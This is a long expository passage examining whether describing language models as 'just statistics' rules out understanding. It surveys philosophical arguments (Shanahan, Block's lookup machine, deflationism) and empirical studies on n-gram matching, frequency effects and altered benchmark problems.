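If language is the totality of texts, a model of texts is by definition a model of language. This doesn't settle the disagreement with Chomsky and Bender, who are asking about the mental grammar or the meaning behind the texts. Borchmann considers it irrelevant whether a model's use of a word like "justice" amounts to human understanding. He compares the model to a calculator, which people find useful without asking whether it understands addition.

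Even Borchmann distinguishes a language model from a frequency table, because the model's vectors let it use similarities between sentences that n-gram counts miss. His "frequency" therefore includes patterns of similarity that a count of exact phrases would not show, which makes it closer to the estimation sense than the counting sense.

It is also less clear than Borchmann suggests which theory the success of language models confirms. If a transformer turned out to write good English because it had learned formal rules, Futrell and Mahowald would count that as a striking victory for generative linguistics. For now, they think the success favours Borchmann's side, because the models came from a tradition that is based on learning from usage and owes little to formal grammar.

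### The reply that people are statistical too

Hinton also defends language models by comparing them with people. In remarks reported by R&D World, he said that "we understand language in much the same way as these large language models". He introduced a small language model in 1985 as a theory of how people learn the meanings of words, not as a technology.

Defenders can use the comparison with the brain to challenge the critic's principle that nothing statistical can understand language. If the human brain is statistical in the same sense, the principle implies that people can't understand language either, which is absurd, so the principle must be false. This argument is valid, but it only removes one objection to machine understanding and gives no evidence that machines understand. It also needs a sense of "statistical" that fits both brains and language models. Predictive processing might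 supply one, but a critic who means the counting sense can deny that people work that way.

Two systems that both make predictions may still work differently. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a post on an online forum, argues that a network can learn to predict human writing without thinking as its writers did. Similar mistakes are weak evidence of similar thinking, because there are many ways to reach a wrong answer. The linguist Philip Resnik, one of the commentators to whom Futrell and Mahowald reply, notes that dolphins find prey by listening for echoes, while sharks can do so by sensing electric fields. Scott Alexander, who uses the comparison with people in his Astral Codex Ten post, also accepts that the algorithms will differ and that some of the differences may matter.

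Hinton has said that understanding is the only way to become really good at predicting the next word. Gelman (2023), in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"*, thinks he is wrong about people. Gelman says he often works like an autocomplete himself in research meetings. Someone describes a problem, it reminds him of an old one, and he tells the story. These answers are useful but shallow, and when they run out he has to stop and reason step by step, which feels quite different.

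Introspection is weak evidence about mechanisms, and a reader commented that the two activities might feel different without being different. But Gelman needs only one case in which useful prediction relies on shallow association to cast doubt on the claim that understanding is "the only way" to predict well. Another reader reversed Hinton's argument, saying that ChatGPT predicts well but does not understand, so understanding can't be the only way. The reader admitted that this premise is about as weak as Hinton's, and both arguments assume an answer to the question in dispute.

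### Shanahan's position

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, is hard to classify as a defender or a critic. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) advises people to remind themselves repeatedly how these systems work before using words like "knows" and "believes". He wrote that when a user asks who first walked on the Moon, the model is really being asked which words are likely to come next, given the distribution of words in human text; "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to both questions.

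To show that the questions differ, he compared two sentences. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. Someone can also know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" even though those words state no fact. A model could therefore learn the pattern of words without learning the fact. But if a model can also plan a route through the region, the comparison doesn't show that it has learned only the pattern.

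Shanahan also wrote that a language model on its own does not "really" know anything, because at a fundamental level it only predicts sequences. Many readers took him to mean that chatbots are just next-token predictors and so cannot have beliefs. On that reading, he committed the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that a system lacks an ability because someone can describe its workings in simpler terms. But a footnote in the original paper indicates that by "really" he meant to ask whether people would still want to use a word once they had learned more about the system.

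In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) regretted having written that many tasks "can be reduced to" next-token prediction, and now preferred "cast as". He denied that "just" and "really" had made him a reductionist, explaining that his subject was the proper use of words. People first used "belief" for creatures that act, find things out and change their behaviour as a result. A person who is asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over and look, which a chatbot that only exchanges text cannot do.

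He therefore ranks systems by how naturally the word "belief" applies to them. The language model alone ranks lowest, since it does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. Simple chatbots rank above it, followed by models that take images, then those that search the web or run programs, and finally those that control a robot or a character in a simulated world.

The example of the pot fits some beliefs better than others, since people don't find out whether 17 is prime by looking. But the ranking separates Shanahan from critics who think that calling a model statistical settles whether it has beliefs. The same statistical model could be a poor candidate for having beliefs on its own and a much better one inside a robot.

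## Whether calling a model statistics rules out understanding

Almost everyone accepts that a language model is statistical in some sense. That description conflicts with understanding only when the speaker adds "just". Shanahan denied that the word made him a reductionist, but most people who say "just statistics" rely on it to rule out understanding.

### What "just" rules out

In *Principles of the Exclusive Muddle*, the linguists Coppock and Beaver (2014) analyse "just" together with "only", "merely", "purely" and similar words. On their account, a speaker who uses "just" is answering a question under discussion, takes for granted that the stated answer or a stronger one is true, and denies the stronger ones. Someone who says "Mary just invited John and Mike" takes for granted that she invited at least those two and denies that she invited anyone else.

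Which answers count as stronger depends on the question. For a guest list, a stronger answer names more people, so "just" means "nobody other than". "John is just a graduate student" relies on a ranking of academic positions, so it means that he ranks no higher than a graduate student. This rules out his being a postdoc, for example, but not his being a father.

"Just statistics" can mean "nothing other than statistics" or "no more than statistics". The first is a claim about what the model consists of, which is a computer carrying out statistical calculations and nothing else. The second ranks the model below things that reason or understand. "Purely" allows only the first reading, while "merely" requires a ranking by what the speaker considers better or worse.

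Evidence about what something is made of doesn't establish how it ranks. Coppock and Beaver give the example of a case in which Australia's competition regulator accused Google of showing misleading advertisements with its search results. The trial judge held that Google was a "mere conduit" for the advertisers' claims, and the regulator appealed, arguing that Google was directly involved in selecting and publishing the advertisements. Both sides could agree that Google was a conduit, so further proof of that would not have settled the case. Similarly, further proof that a language model is statistical doesn't show that it is no more than that.

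What would show it depends on the alternatives the speaker has in mind.

| Question people are discussing | What "just statistics" rules out | Is it enough that the model is statistical? |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the model's behaviour come from? | rules that engineers wrote by hand | yes, if they fitted all of it to data |
| How does it answer new questions? | general procedures, such as carrying in addition | no, because a fitted model can contain them |
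| Does it understand what it writes? | understanding | only if nothing statistical can understand |

Saying that a model "isn't just statistics" is ambiguous too. It can mean that the model is statistical and also understands, or that "statistics" is the wrong label. Everyday uses of "not just" vary in the same way. "Mary didn't just invite John and Mike" implies that she did invite them, but "We're not just engaged, we're married" does not imply that the couple are still engaged.

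### The premise that usually goes unstated

Some arguments against understanding fail because "statistical" changes its meaning midway. This one keeps the same meaning throughout:

1. One can describe everything a language model does as statistical calculation.
2. If one can describe everything a system does as statistical calculation, the system does not understand anything.
3. Therefore language models do not understand anything.

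People tend to describe a model as statistics and conclude that it doesn't understand, without stating the premise that connects the two. The argument is valid once that premise is included, so if the description is accurate, the remaining question is whether the premise is true.

Millière and Buckner coined the name "redescription fallacy" for arguments that language models can't be good models of some cognitive capacity because their operations are only statistical calculations, linear algebra or next-token predictions. They reply that such an argument works only if there is evidence that a system of that kind is "inherently incapable" of the capacity. Otherwise one could argue that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, or that a brain can't think because it is a collection of firing neurons.

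In the piano example, the description "hammers striking strings" leaves out which strings the hammers strike, and the harmony depends on that. Pressing C, E and G together produces a major chord, while pressing C, C sharp and D together produces a clash, though hammers strike strings in both cases. A piano made only of strings, hammers and a case can still produce harmony, because harmony isn't an extra part of the piano.

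Some descriptions do rule out an ability. A painting of a piano consists of canvas and paint, and no arrangement of canvas and paint will play a chord. A critic therefore has to show that statistical calculation is likewise incapable of producing understanding. The piano and the brain do not prove that it is capable, because they refute only the general rule that a system described in simple terms cannot have a more complex ability.

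No single neuron understands anything, yet humans do. So the fact that no single multiplication in a language model understands anything doesn't establish the missing premise.

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that the definitions of reasoning in his field do not fit how language models are trained and generate text. To illustrate this, he treats a model as a Markov kernel, a rule that assigns each context a probability distribution over the next token. On this view, outputs that look like reasoning reflect statistical regularities in the kernel rather than explicit logical mechanisms.

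The kernel description is accurate, but the words "rather than" need further support. A program that adds by carrying has an explicit mechanism for addition, and it is also a kernel if it takes "37 + 45 =" as its context and gives "82" a probability of 1. Højer's weaker point, that nothing in this description guarantees logical consistency, is correct, because a kernel can contain a sound procedure, a faulty one or a lookup table.

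The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can study a system that processes information: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) apply these levels to language models. Engineers know the hardware, the series of matrix multiplications and the training objective, but struggle to tell what procedure the trained parameters carry out. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that arguments from the simplicity of the training objective rest on misconceptions about optimisation. Like Alexander's argument about levels, this counters one reason for denying that models understand, but it doesn't show that any model does.

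### A machine that its description does discredit

A description in non-mental terms can sometimes show that a system lacks intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block imagined such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue against the view that anything able to reply sensibly to whatever people say is intelligent.

English has a finite number of words, so people could type only a finite number of conversations in an hour. Block imagines a team of programmers listing every hour-long conversation in which one side always replies sensibly, perhaps as his Aunt Bertha would. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the person replies, the machine picks at random from the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of the one it picked.

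Block's imagined machine could talk sensibly about anything for an hour, yet he concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it made would be one that a programmer had already thought of for that very conversation.

Block considers the machine unintelligent because it does only the most elementary processing, not because people wrote its replies. He says that an identical machine created by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, although nobody had written its replies. He suggests that intelligence may require abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but admits that he can't say exactly what is needed. He also denies that a designed machine can only display its designers' intelligence, since engineers could give it general ways of learning and solving problems. So learning from human writing does not by itself mean that a language model displays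 only the writers' intelligence.

A low-level description counts against an ability only if it fits systems without the ability better than systems with it. If a machine looks up every reply in a list, saying so describes its procedure, even though it uses no mental terms. Saying that the machine's parts move and carry electric currents may be just as true, but that would also fit a machine that worked out its replies. For addition, "statistical calculation" fits both a table of sums and a fitted model that adds, while "looks up stored sums" fits only the table.

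Block's machine could never exist in practice. He cites an estimate that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 such sentences could then go in

(10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup>

ways, far more than there are particles in the universe. This doesn't affect Block's argument, because a claim about the concept of intelligence has to hold for any machine that is logically possible. But it does affect the comparison with language models. Llama 3.1 405B has about 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> parameters, so it can't hold a separate reply for every conversation.

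Block suggested a smaller, more realistic version that combines a modest store of conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program that imitated a psychiatrist. ELIZA looked for key words and ranked them, with "father" above "everybody". If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it could ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Block thought this hybrid might do as well as most people in a conversation test, since people get bored and misread sentences.

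Millière and Buckner propose using Block's machine as a null hypothesis for language models, meaning an assumption that stands until evidence refutes it. The possibility is worth taking seriously because the training text contains conversations by hundreds of millions of people, and neural networks can memorise the answers to millions of randomly labelled examples, which have no rule to learn. Millière and Buckner think the evidence refutes the hypothesis for current models, because these models can also blend patterns into new text. Experiments are needed to determine whether they are right.

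Block also imagined a case that is more useful to critics. A computer calculates the path of every particle in a philosopher's body and makes a robot type whatever the philosopher would have typed. The computer's processing is complex, but Block thinks the machine is only mimicking philosophy. A critic could say that a language model likewise works out what a writer would write without thinking the writer's thoughts. But Block admits that his case for this example is incomplete and that intuitions about such machines are easy to manipulate. The example makes the critic's position easier to imagine but gives it little independent support.

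### Two conditions for explaining a mind away

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine arguments that use a model's training or mechanism to explain away its apparent mind. Some of these arguments treat a mental explanation as unnecessary because another explanation is enough, while others treat it as ruled out because the model lacks something that a mind requires. The table paraphrases the paper's examples.

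| | Mental explanation is superfluous | Mental explanation is excluded |
|---|---|---|
| **Based on training** | A model reports experiences because it learned from text in which people describe theirs. | Understanding language requires a history of working out what other speakers intend, which a model does not have. |
| **Based on mechanism** | A model seems to state its beliefs, but next-token prediction fully explains what it writes. | Only something with a body can feel pain, and a model that multiplies matrices has no body. |

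People who say "It's just predicting the next token" are usually arguing that a mental explanation is unnecessary. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, this argument works only if the non-mental explanation competes with the mental one, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and is the better of the two.

Two explanations of the same event can both be correct. If someone reaches for a glass, a neuroscientist can explain the movement by nerve signals and a friend can explain it by thirst, and most people accept both. A critic who thinks that explaining a model's output by matrix multiplication rules out explaining it by beliefs must either say the same about nerve signals and human beliefs or explain why the two cases differ. Some philosophers think that physical causes make mental ones redundant, but that view makes it hard to see how thirst could cause anyone to reach for a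 glass.

Explanations based on training are also often compatible with understanding, because next-token prediction covers many tasks, including some reasoning problems. For example, continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is an exercise in logic.

Even when two explanations compete, the simpler one is preferable only if they are otherwise equally good. Grzankowski and colleagues consider the Sally-Anne test, in which someone moves an object while Sally is away and the model has to say where Sally will look for it. Whether the model names the original place or the new one, one can say that it predicted the next token. The explanation that the model can keep track of other people's beliefs is riskier, because it implies that the model will also pass related tests.

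A critic may answer that "just prediction" implies that the model will fail when researchers reword the test. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this forecast comes from a further hypothesis, that the model relies on superficial patterns. A model that predicts the next token could rely on such patterns or have a general ability to track beliefs. Robustness tests can help decide between these possibilities, so the critic would do better to argue directly that the model relies on superficial patterns.

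Other arguments hold that a mental explanation is ruled out. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that text from a language model is not grounded in communicative intent, partly because its training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Grzankowski and colleagues object that a model may learn to represent what people think and want because this helps it predict their words or earn their approval. They add that cognitive science has not established what history or kind of body a mind requires. Critics therefore still have to justify such requirements, though this objection does not refute them.

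### Reports of experience

Grzankowski and colleagues concede that training models on text in which people describe what they feel plausibly explains in full why the models produce similar descriptions. They also accept that this explanation competes with the explanation that the models are conscious.

Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose someone gives a model a 10% chance of being conscious. They think that a model trained on human text would describe feelings in 95% of suitable conversations if it were conscious and in 90% if it were not. After reading such a description, they should put the chance of consciousness at

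(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.90) ≈ 0.105.

The report raises the probability that the model is conscious by only half a percentage point. If an unconscious model would describe feelings in only 1% of such conversations, the same report would raise that probability to about 0.91. Training on human reports therefore makes a model's own reports weak evidence of consciousness, but the training is not evidence that the model is unconscious.

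The same argument is much weaker for skills. A model can copy "I feel sad" from its training text whether or not it feels anything, but it can't copy the answer to a sum that nobody has written down. Grzankowski and colleagues make a similar distinction. They think people can cautiously attribute beliefs and desires to models on undemanding accounts of those states, but they advise much more caution about consciousness. On one undemanding account, a belief is an internal state that has a content and plays the right part in producing behaviour.

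### Where a reduction should stop

Descriptions such as "matrix multiplication" and "pattern-matching" are not enough for a user to decide whether to rely on a model's answer, because they fit every answer it gives. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling case. Both descriptions apply equally to a sound diagnosis and an absurd one. The doctor needs to know whether the model tracks how the disease's causes and symptoms depend on each other or only which medical words tend to occur together.

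The doctor could look at past results instead, but a model might score 95% on a medical benchmark by using shortcuts. Checking similar cases is difficult too, because which cases are similar depends on the patient's disease, which the doctor is still trying to identify. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that anyone who distinguishes trustworthy pattern-matching from the other kind brings back the concept of understanding "in all but name".

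This is a good argument for drawing the distinction, but a critic can accept it and still object to the word "understanding". If the word means tracking the structure of a disease, a model might have it. Someone who thinks understanding also requires consciousness or a shared life with other speakers will mean something else by the word. The doctor's decision about this diagnosis may not depend on that disagreement.

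Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why people who want to reduce a model to something simpler stop at next-token prediction, when they could go further and call it "just a number cruncher". The natural answer is that developers adjusted the numbers to make the model predict tokens, so prediction is its function. By the same reasoning, answering questions and giving advice are also its functions, because developers then train it further to do both.

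Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate this with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company seems to have changed the basic product little since its introduction. The researchers think WD-40 is therefore still just a water displacer, and that language models are more like Play-Doh. This is a good reason to call a chatbot a question answerer, but it doesn't show that the chatbot understands the questions, since a toy can have a function without understanding anything.

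Their main comparison is with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which the biologist Richard Dawkins popularised in the 1970s. On this view, natural selection acts only on genes, and genes build organisms. Critics point to selfish genetic elements, stretches of DNA that spread by making extra copies of themselves even when this disrupts the rest of the genome. To explain the conflict, a biologist has to consider selection on both the element and the whole genome.

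The philosopher David Hull distinguished "replicators", the units that are copied, from "interactors", the units that interact with their surroundings, such as organisms. An interactor's success affects how often its replicators are copied. Grzankowski and colleagues compare tokens to replicators, and sentences and paragraphs to the larger units that replicators build. A model assembles an answer token by token, but this does not explain why the answer is coherent. Explaining that requires describing the network of relations among tokens that the model has learned.

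They also imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so prediction cannot explain why the baseball model knows who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but is bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. A critic can easily reply that the models learned from different text. This reply goes beyond "just next-token prediction", as does "token network mapping", the paper's own phrase for what models do besides predicting, but neither refers to anything mental. The analogy with genes therefore supports adding a higher level of explanation but leaves open whether that level involves understanding.

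### Independent evidence for human minds

Most of these replies to "just statistics" rely partly on comparing models with people. A critic can answer that we have evidence of human minds beyond the text people write. Each of us knows from our own case that a brain can think and feel, and other people have similar bodies and behave in similar ways.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues grant that we have much more evidence of a mind when we meet another person than when we talk to a chatbot. They still think that a coherent conversation is a reason to attribute a mind unless something counts against it, and they doubt that skin or a circulatory system matters in principle. They quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who says we would never need to see a lifelong pen-pal to infer that they had a mind. He therefore thinks it would be arbitrary to deny a mind to a machine that wrote equally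 well merely because it was a machine.

Block's machine, which answers from a stored list, limits what the pen-pal example can show. It could also write sensible letters, at least up to some fixed length, but we would no longer infer understanding from them once we learned how it worked. Block thinks common sense and experiments in cognitive psychology both count against the idea that people answer this way. That evidence is about people, so we would have to study a language model to get comparable evidence about it.

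The critic's reply is therefore reasonable, but it shows only that we have less reason to attribute a mind to a model than to a person, not that statistical calculation can't produce one. The reply is also stronger for feelings such as pain than for abilities such as addition. Our best evidence that other people feel pain is that we feel it ourselves, but a teacher can find out whether a pupil can add by setting new sums, and the same test works for a model.

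## Whether models do more than repeat word frequencies

Researchers can test whether a model is "statistical" in the counting sense by comparing what it writes with what word frequencies alone would produce. If a model only repeated the word frequencies in its training text, its predictions would follow those frequencies closely, and it would fail wherever the text contained no relevant sequence or made a wrong answer look likely.

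### Why a Markov chain need not be a table

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that any language model with a limited context is equivalent to a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. Because n-gram models are Markov chains too, the result can seem to show that the critics are right and a language model is a very large n-gram model.

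But the equivalence depends on treating the entire context as the state, not just the last word or two. Suppose a model has only two tokens, 0 and 1, and a context of at most three tokens. There are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible contexts of one, two or three tokens. If the context is 011 and the program draws 0, the oldest token drops out and the new context is 110. If it draws 1, the new context is 111. The model's probabilities for 0 and 1 are therefore the chain's probabilities of moving from 011 to 110 and 111. Zekri and colleagues trained a small transformer with this vocabulary and context length and wrote out the probability of every move.

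Nobody could do that for a real model. With 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, the number of full contexts is

50,000<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 10<sup>4,699</sup>.

A training text of 15 trillion tokens contains at most 15 trillion of the possible contexts, or about one in 10<sup>4,686</sup>. A table of observed counts would be almost entirely empty, yet the model gives probabilities for every context. Zekri and colleagues make the same comparison for GPT-3, which was trained on about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> tokens and has about 10<sup>9,632</sup> possible transitions. They see the difficulty as explaining how a model can estimate so many transitions well after being trained on so few.

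The proof doesn't depend on how a model computes its probabilities, so it applies equally to a program that looks up counts and to one that adds numbers by carrying digits. It does imply that a model can't use information that has dropped out of its context unless something outside the model stores it. It also implies that if a model runs for long enough, its prompt stops affecting its output. The small transformer reached that point after about 300 steps at a temperature of 1 and after 30 at a temperature of 2.

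*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* denies that language models are Markovian, but there the word means that a model only moves between tokens at the frequencies found in its training data. Manheim goes too far when he adds that even GPT-2 had internal states that no Markov process could describe. A transformer computes its internal states from the context, and those states help determine the chain's probabilities, so a model can have rich internal states and still be a Markov chain in the formal sense.

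### How often counts match a model's prediction

A more direct test is to compare a model's predictions with counts from its training text. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) did this with a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. He also trained a larger model on Wikipedia.

Nguyen's rules are more flexible than ordinary n-grams. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed those three words in the training text. Another drops "tired" and counts what followed "the dog". A third counts what followed "the", then any word, then "dog". With up to seven tokens of context, there are 378 such rules. For each prediction, Nguyen found the rule whose probabilities came closest to the model's. That rule and the model had the same most likely next token for 79% of predictions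 on the children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia.

These figures are high, but they depend on choosing the rule after seeing the model's prediction. The table shows how often the favourites matched on the children's stories when Nguyen allowed different sets of rules. (The 79% comes from a slightly different measure of closeness.)

| Rule compared with the model | Up to 1 token of context | Up to 3 | Up to 5 | Up to 7 |
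|---|---|---|---|---|
| longest recent sequence that occurs in the training text | 30.0% | 48.7% | 54.6% | 56.7% |
| closest rule that uses an exact recent sequence | 30.0% | 52.2% | 61.5% | 65.6% |
| closest of all the rules | 30.0% | 54.3% | 68.8% | 78.0% |

Only the method in the first row could replace the model, because it selects a rule without using the model's prediction. It matches the model's top prediction at most 57% of the time. In the other rows, the model's prediction helps select the rule, and a longer list of rules makes a match more likely. Nguyen therefore calls his rules descriptions rather than explanations, since no one can use them to tell in advance which rule will fit.

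Some of the mismatches may be noise rather than signs of something more sophisticated than counting. Nguyen trained the same model five times with the data in a different order, and the predictions that varied most between runs tended to fit the rules worst. The matches are ambiguous too, because a count table and a skilled writer would both predict "upon" after "Once". Small differences also accumulate over a passage. If each token had an independent 79% chance of matching, all the tokens in a 20-token sentence would match less than 1% of the time.

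Early in training, the model's predictions moved closer to those of the simple rules. Later they moved away from rules that used four tokens or fewer, but kept getting closer to rules that used six or seven. So this model learned something like short n-gram counts, then partly stopped relying on them.

Transformers are not especially good at reproducing tables of word counts. An earlier proof showed that a transformer can represent any n-gram model, but *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) reports that transformers learned n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities less well than count-based methods did.

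Nguyen's models were small and his texts fairly simple. He thinks leading models clearly go well beyond such rules, for instance when asked for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. His study supports a limited form of the counting claim, that short sequences account for much of what a small model writes in simple text.

### Where frequency still matters

A model can do more than repeat word frequencies and still depend on them. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted that models trained to predict the next word would do better on common tasks and when the answer was probable, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant.

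The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". Anyone who knows the method can decode any message by shifting the letters back. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. The improbable answers were scrambled sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

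| Task | Condition | GPT-4 | Contrasting condition | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| decode a cipher with a shift of 13 | probable answer | 51% | improbable answer | 13% |
| put a reversed list of words back in order | probable answer | 97% | improbable answer | 53% |
| write a sentence in the same cipher | probable sentence | 21% | improbable sentence | 11% |
| translate into Pig Latin | common version | 42% | rare version | 23% |

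GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how common the task was. A cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places is a popular way to hide spoilers on internet forums, and it is about 60 times as common in internet text as a shift of 2. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" from the common cipher, but it decoded the rare one as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it". It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the answer wrong when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

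McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why models decode ciphers more accurately when the answer is probable. The probability of an answer given the cipher text is proportional to the probability of the cipher text given the answer, multiplied by how probable the answer is in general. A model that decodes letters imperfectly may therefore choose a common word over the correct but rarer one.

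| | Fit with the enciphered letters | Probability in ordinary text | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| rare word (correct) | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.00095 |
| common word (wrong) | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

The model gives the wrong word about twice the probability of the right one, although the letters are much stronger evidence for the right one. If it decoded perfectly, the 0.02 would be zero and the frequencies would make no difference. Frequency therefore matters most when a model is uncertain. McCoy and colleagues assume only that a good predictor should behave as if it did this calculation, not that a model explicitly carries it out.

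These results support the critics' suspicion that training on text leaves lasting habits, but not the claim that models only repeat frequencies. Probably nobody had written the sentence about the jungle of dogs before the experiment, so a table of word sequences would almost never produce sentences like it. GPT-4 decoded about one in eight of them exactly. McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models can't do them. People are sensitive to frequency too, and recognise common words faster than rare ones.

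GPT-4 answered these questions without working through them first. A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated most of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step before it answers. o1's accuracy on the cipher still depended on how probable the answer was, ranging from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

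The effect of task rarity on accuracy had mostly disappeared. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. But it used far more tokens for the rare version, which suggests the task was harder for it. The effect on accuracy returned when the researchers made the tasks more difficult. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse.

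Later work fits this pattern. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method in which a model first works out general instructions for a kind of task. On shift ciphers, the method helped more with uncommon shifts than with common ones, possibly because the instructions explained what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. A lack of such guidance could explain part of the trouble models have with rare ciphers. But the results varied, and GPT-4o did worse with the method at a shift of 10.

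Word frequency also affects how well models handle grammar. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether models can still tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones when the words become rarer. When models had to classify sentences as acceptable or unacceptable, accuracy on one set of passive sentences fell from 91.4% with common words to 76.2% with the rarest. Accuracy on a second measure, which compares the probabilities models give to the grammatical and the ungrammatical sentence, fell from 80.4% to 65.8% on the same set but barely changed on sentences with causative verbs (73.8% to 74.1%).

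Some of the decline may come from not knowing the words. "She was helped by a friend" is grammatical and "She was smiled by a friend" is not, because only some verbs can be made passive. Someone who knows this rule can still go wrong with an unfamiliar verb. *FreqBLiMP* attributes the decline to an interaction between rare words, the constructions each word allows and how familiar the local phrase is, rather than to a simple loss of abstract grammar.

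### Familiar problems with altered details

Changing a familiar problem is another way to test whether a model has memorized the answer or can work it out. GSM8K is a popular collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems, and models may have seen some of its test questions in training. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of these questions into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models on them.

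Most models did worse on the new versions, though GPT-4o's drop was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Gemma2-9B scored over 12 percentage points higher on its best set of 100 questions than on its worst. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

Part of that evidence has since weakened. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models, all with openly available parameters. The original comparison used only 100 questions, and a model that solves 80% of such problems will often score four points higher or lower by luck. The 50 versions of a question are also not independent evidence, because a model that gets one version wrong tends to get the others wrong. Once the researchers accounted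 for both issues, only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, which the original researchers had meant to avoid. After allowing for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. This shows that a lower score can come from harder arithmetic rather than a failure to recognise the problem, though those models may still depend partly on frequency, since larger numbers are also rarer in text. For five of the eight models, the change was also no longer significant under any of four other wordings of the instructions and worked examples.

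Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine Mirzadeh and colleagues' most striking test, which added to each problem a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Llama 3 8B and o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell substantially for every model tested, by over 65% for Phi-3-mini. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause usually didn't help.

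This is good evidence that the models of 2024 had learned to use every number they were given, perhaps because nearly every number in a school problem matters, but it is weak evidence that they were repeating word frequencies. To reach 185, a model has to double 44, subtract 5 and add three numbers. It did this arithmetic correctly, and its mistake was deciding to subtract the 5.

Small models still have some of these weaknesses. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) tested three models of at most eight billion parameters, and all scored lower on the altered problems in GSM-Symbolic than on the originals. Training focused on the logical relationships in a problem raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the altered problems from 52.9% to 79.6%, while ordinary training on worked solutions raised it to 70.7%. The weakness therefore depends partly on how developers train a model, not simply on its being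 a language model.

A well-known riddle shows the same kind of error without arithmetic. A boy and his father are in a car crash, the father dies, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate on him, he's my son." The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024 people began giving chatbots a version that states that the surgeon is the boy's father. The chatbots often still answered that the surgeon was his mother, because the text closely resembled the original.

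People also make mistakes when a question sounds familiar. Grzankowski and colleagues point to the Moses illusion, in which many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. They know that it was Noah, but the question is so familiar that they don't notice the wrong name. Early or smaller language models often gave the same answer. The illusion doesn't show that people can't read, so a similar error by a model doesn't prove that the model only matches familiar text.

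The distinction at issue is between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of the word "strawberry", in which models have struggled to count the letter "r". A tokenizer may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model doesn't receive the individual letters. They compare this to a problem with eyesight instead of one with thinking. (The explanation can't cover every failure with letters. McCoy and colleagues checked that GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of a set of 1,000 single-token words before they blamed the cipher errors on probability.)

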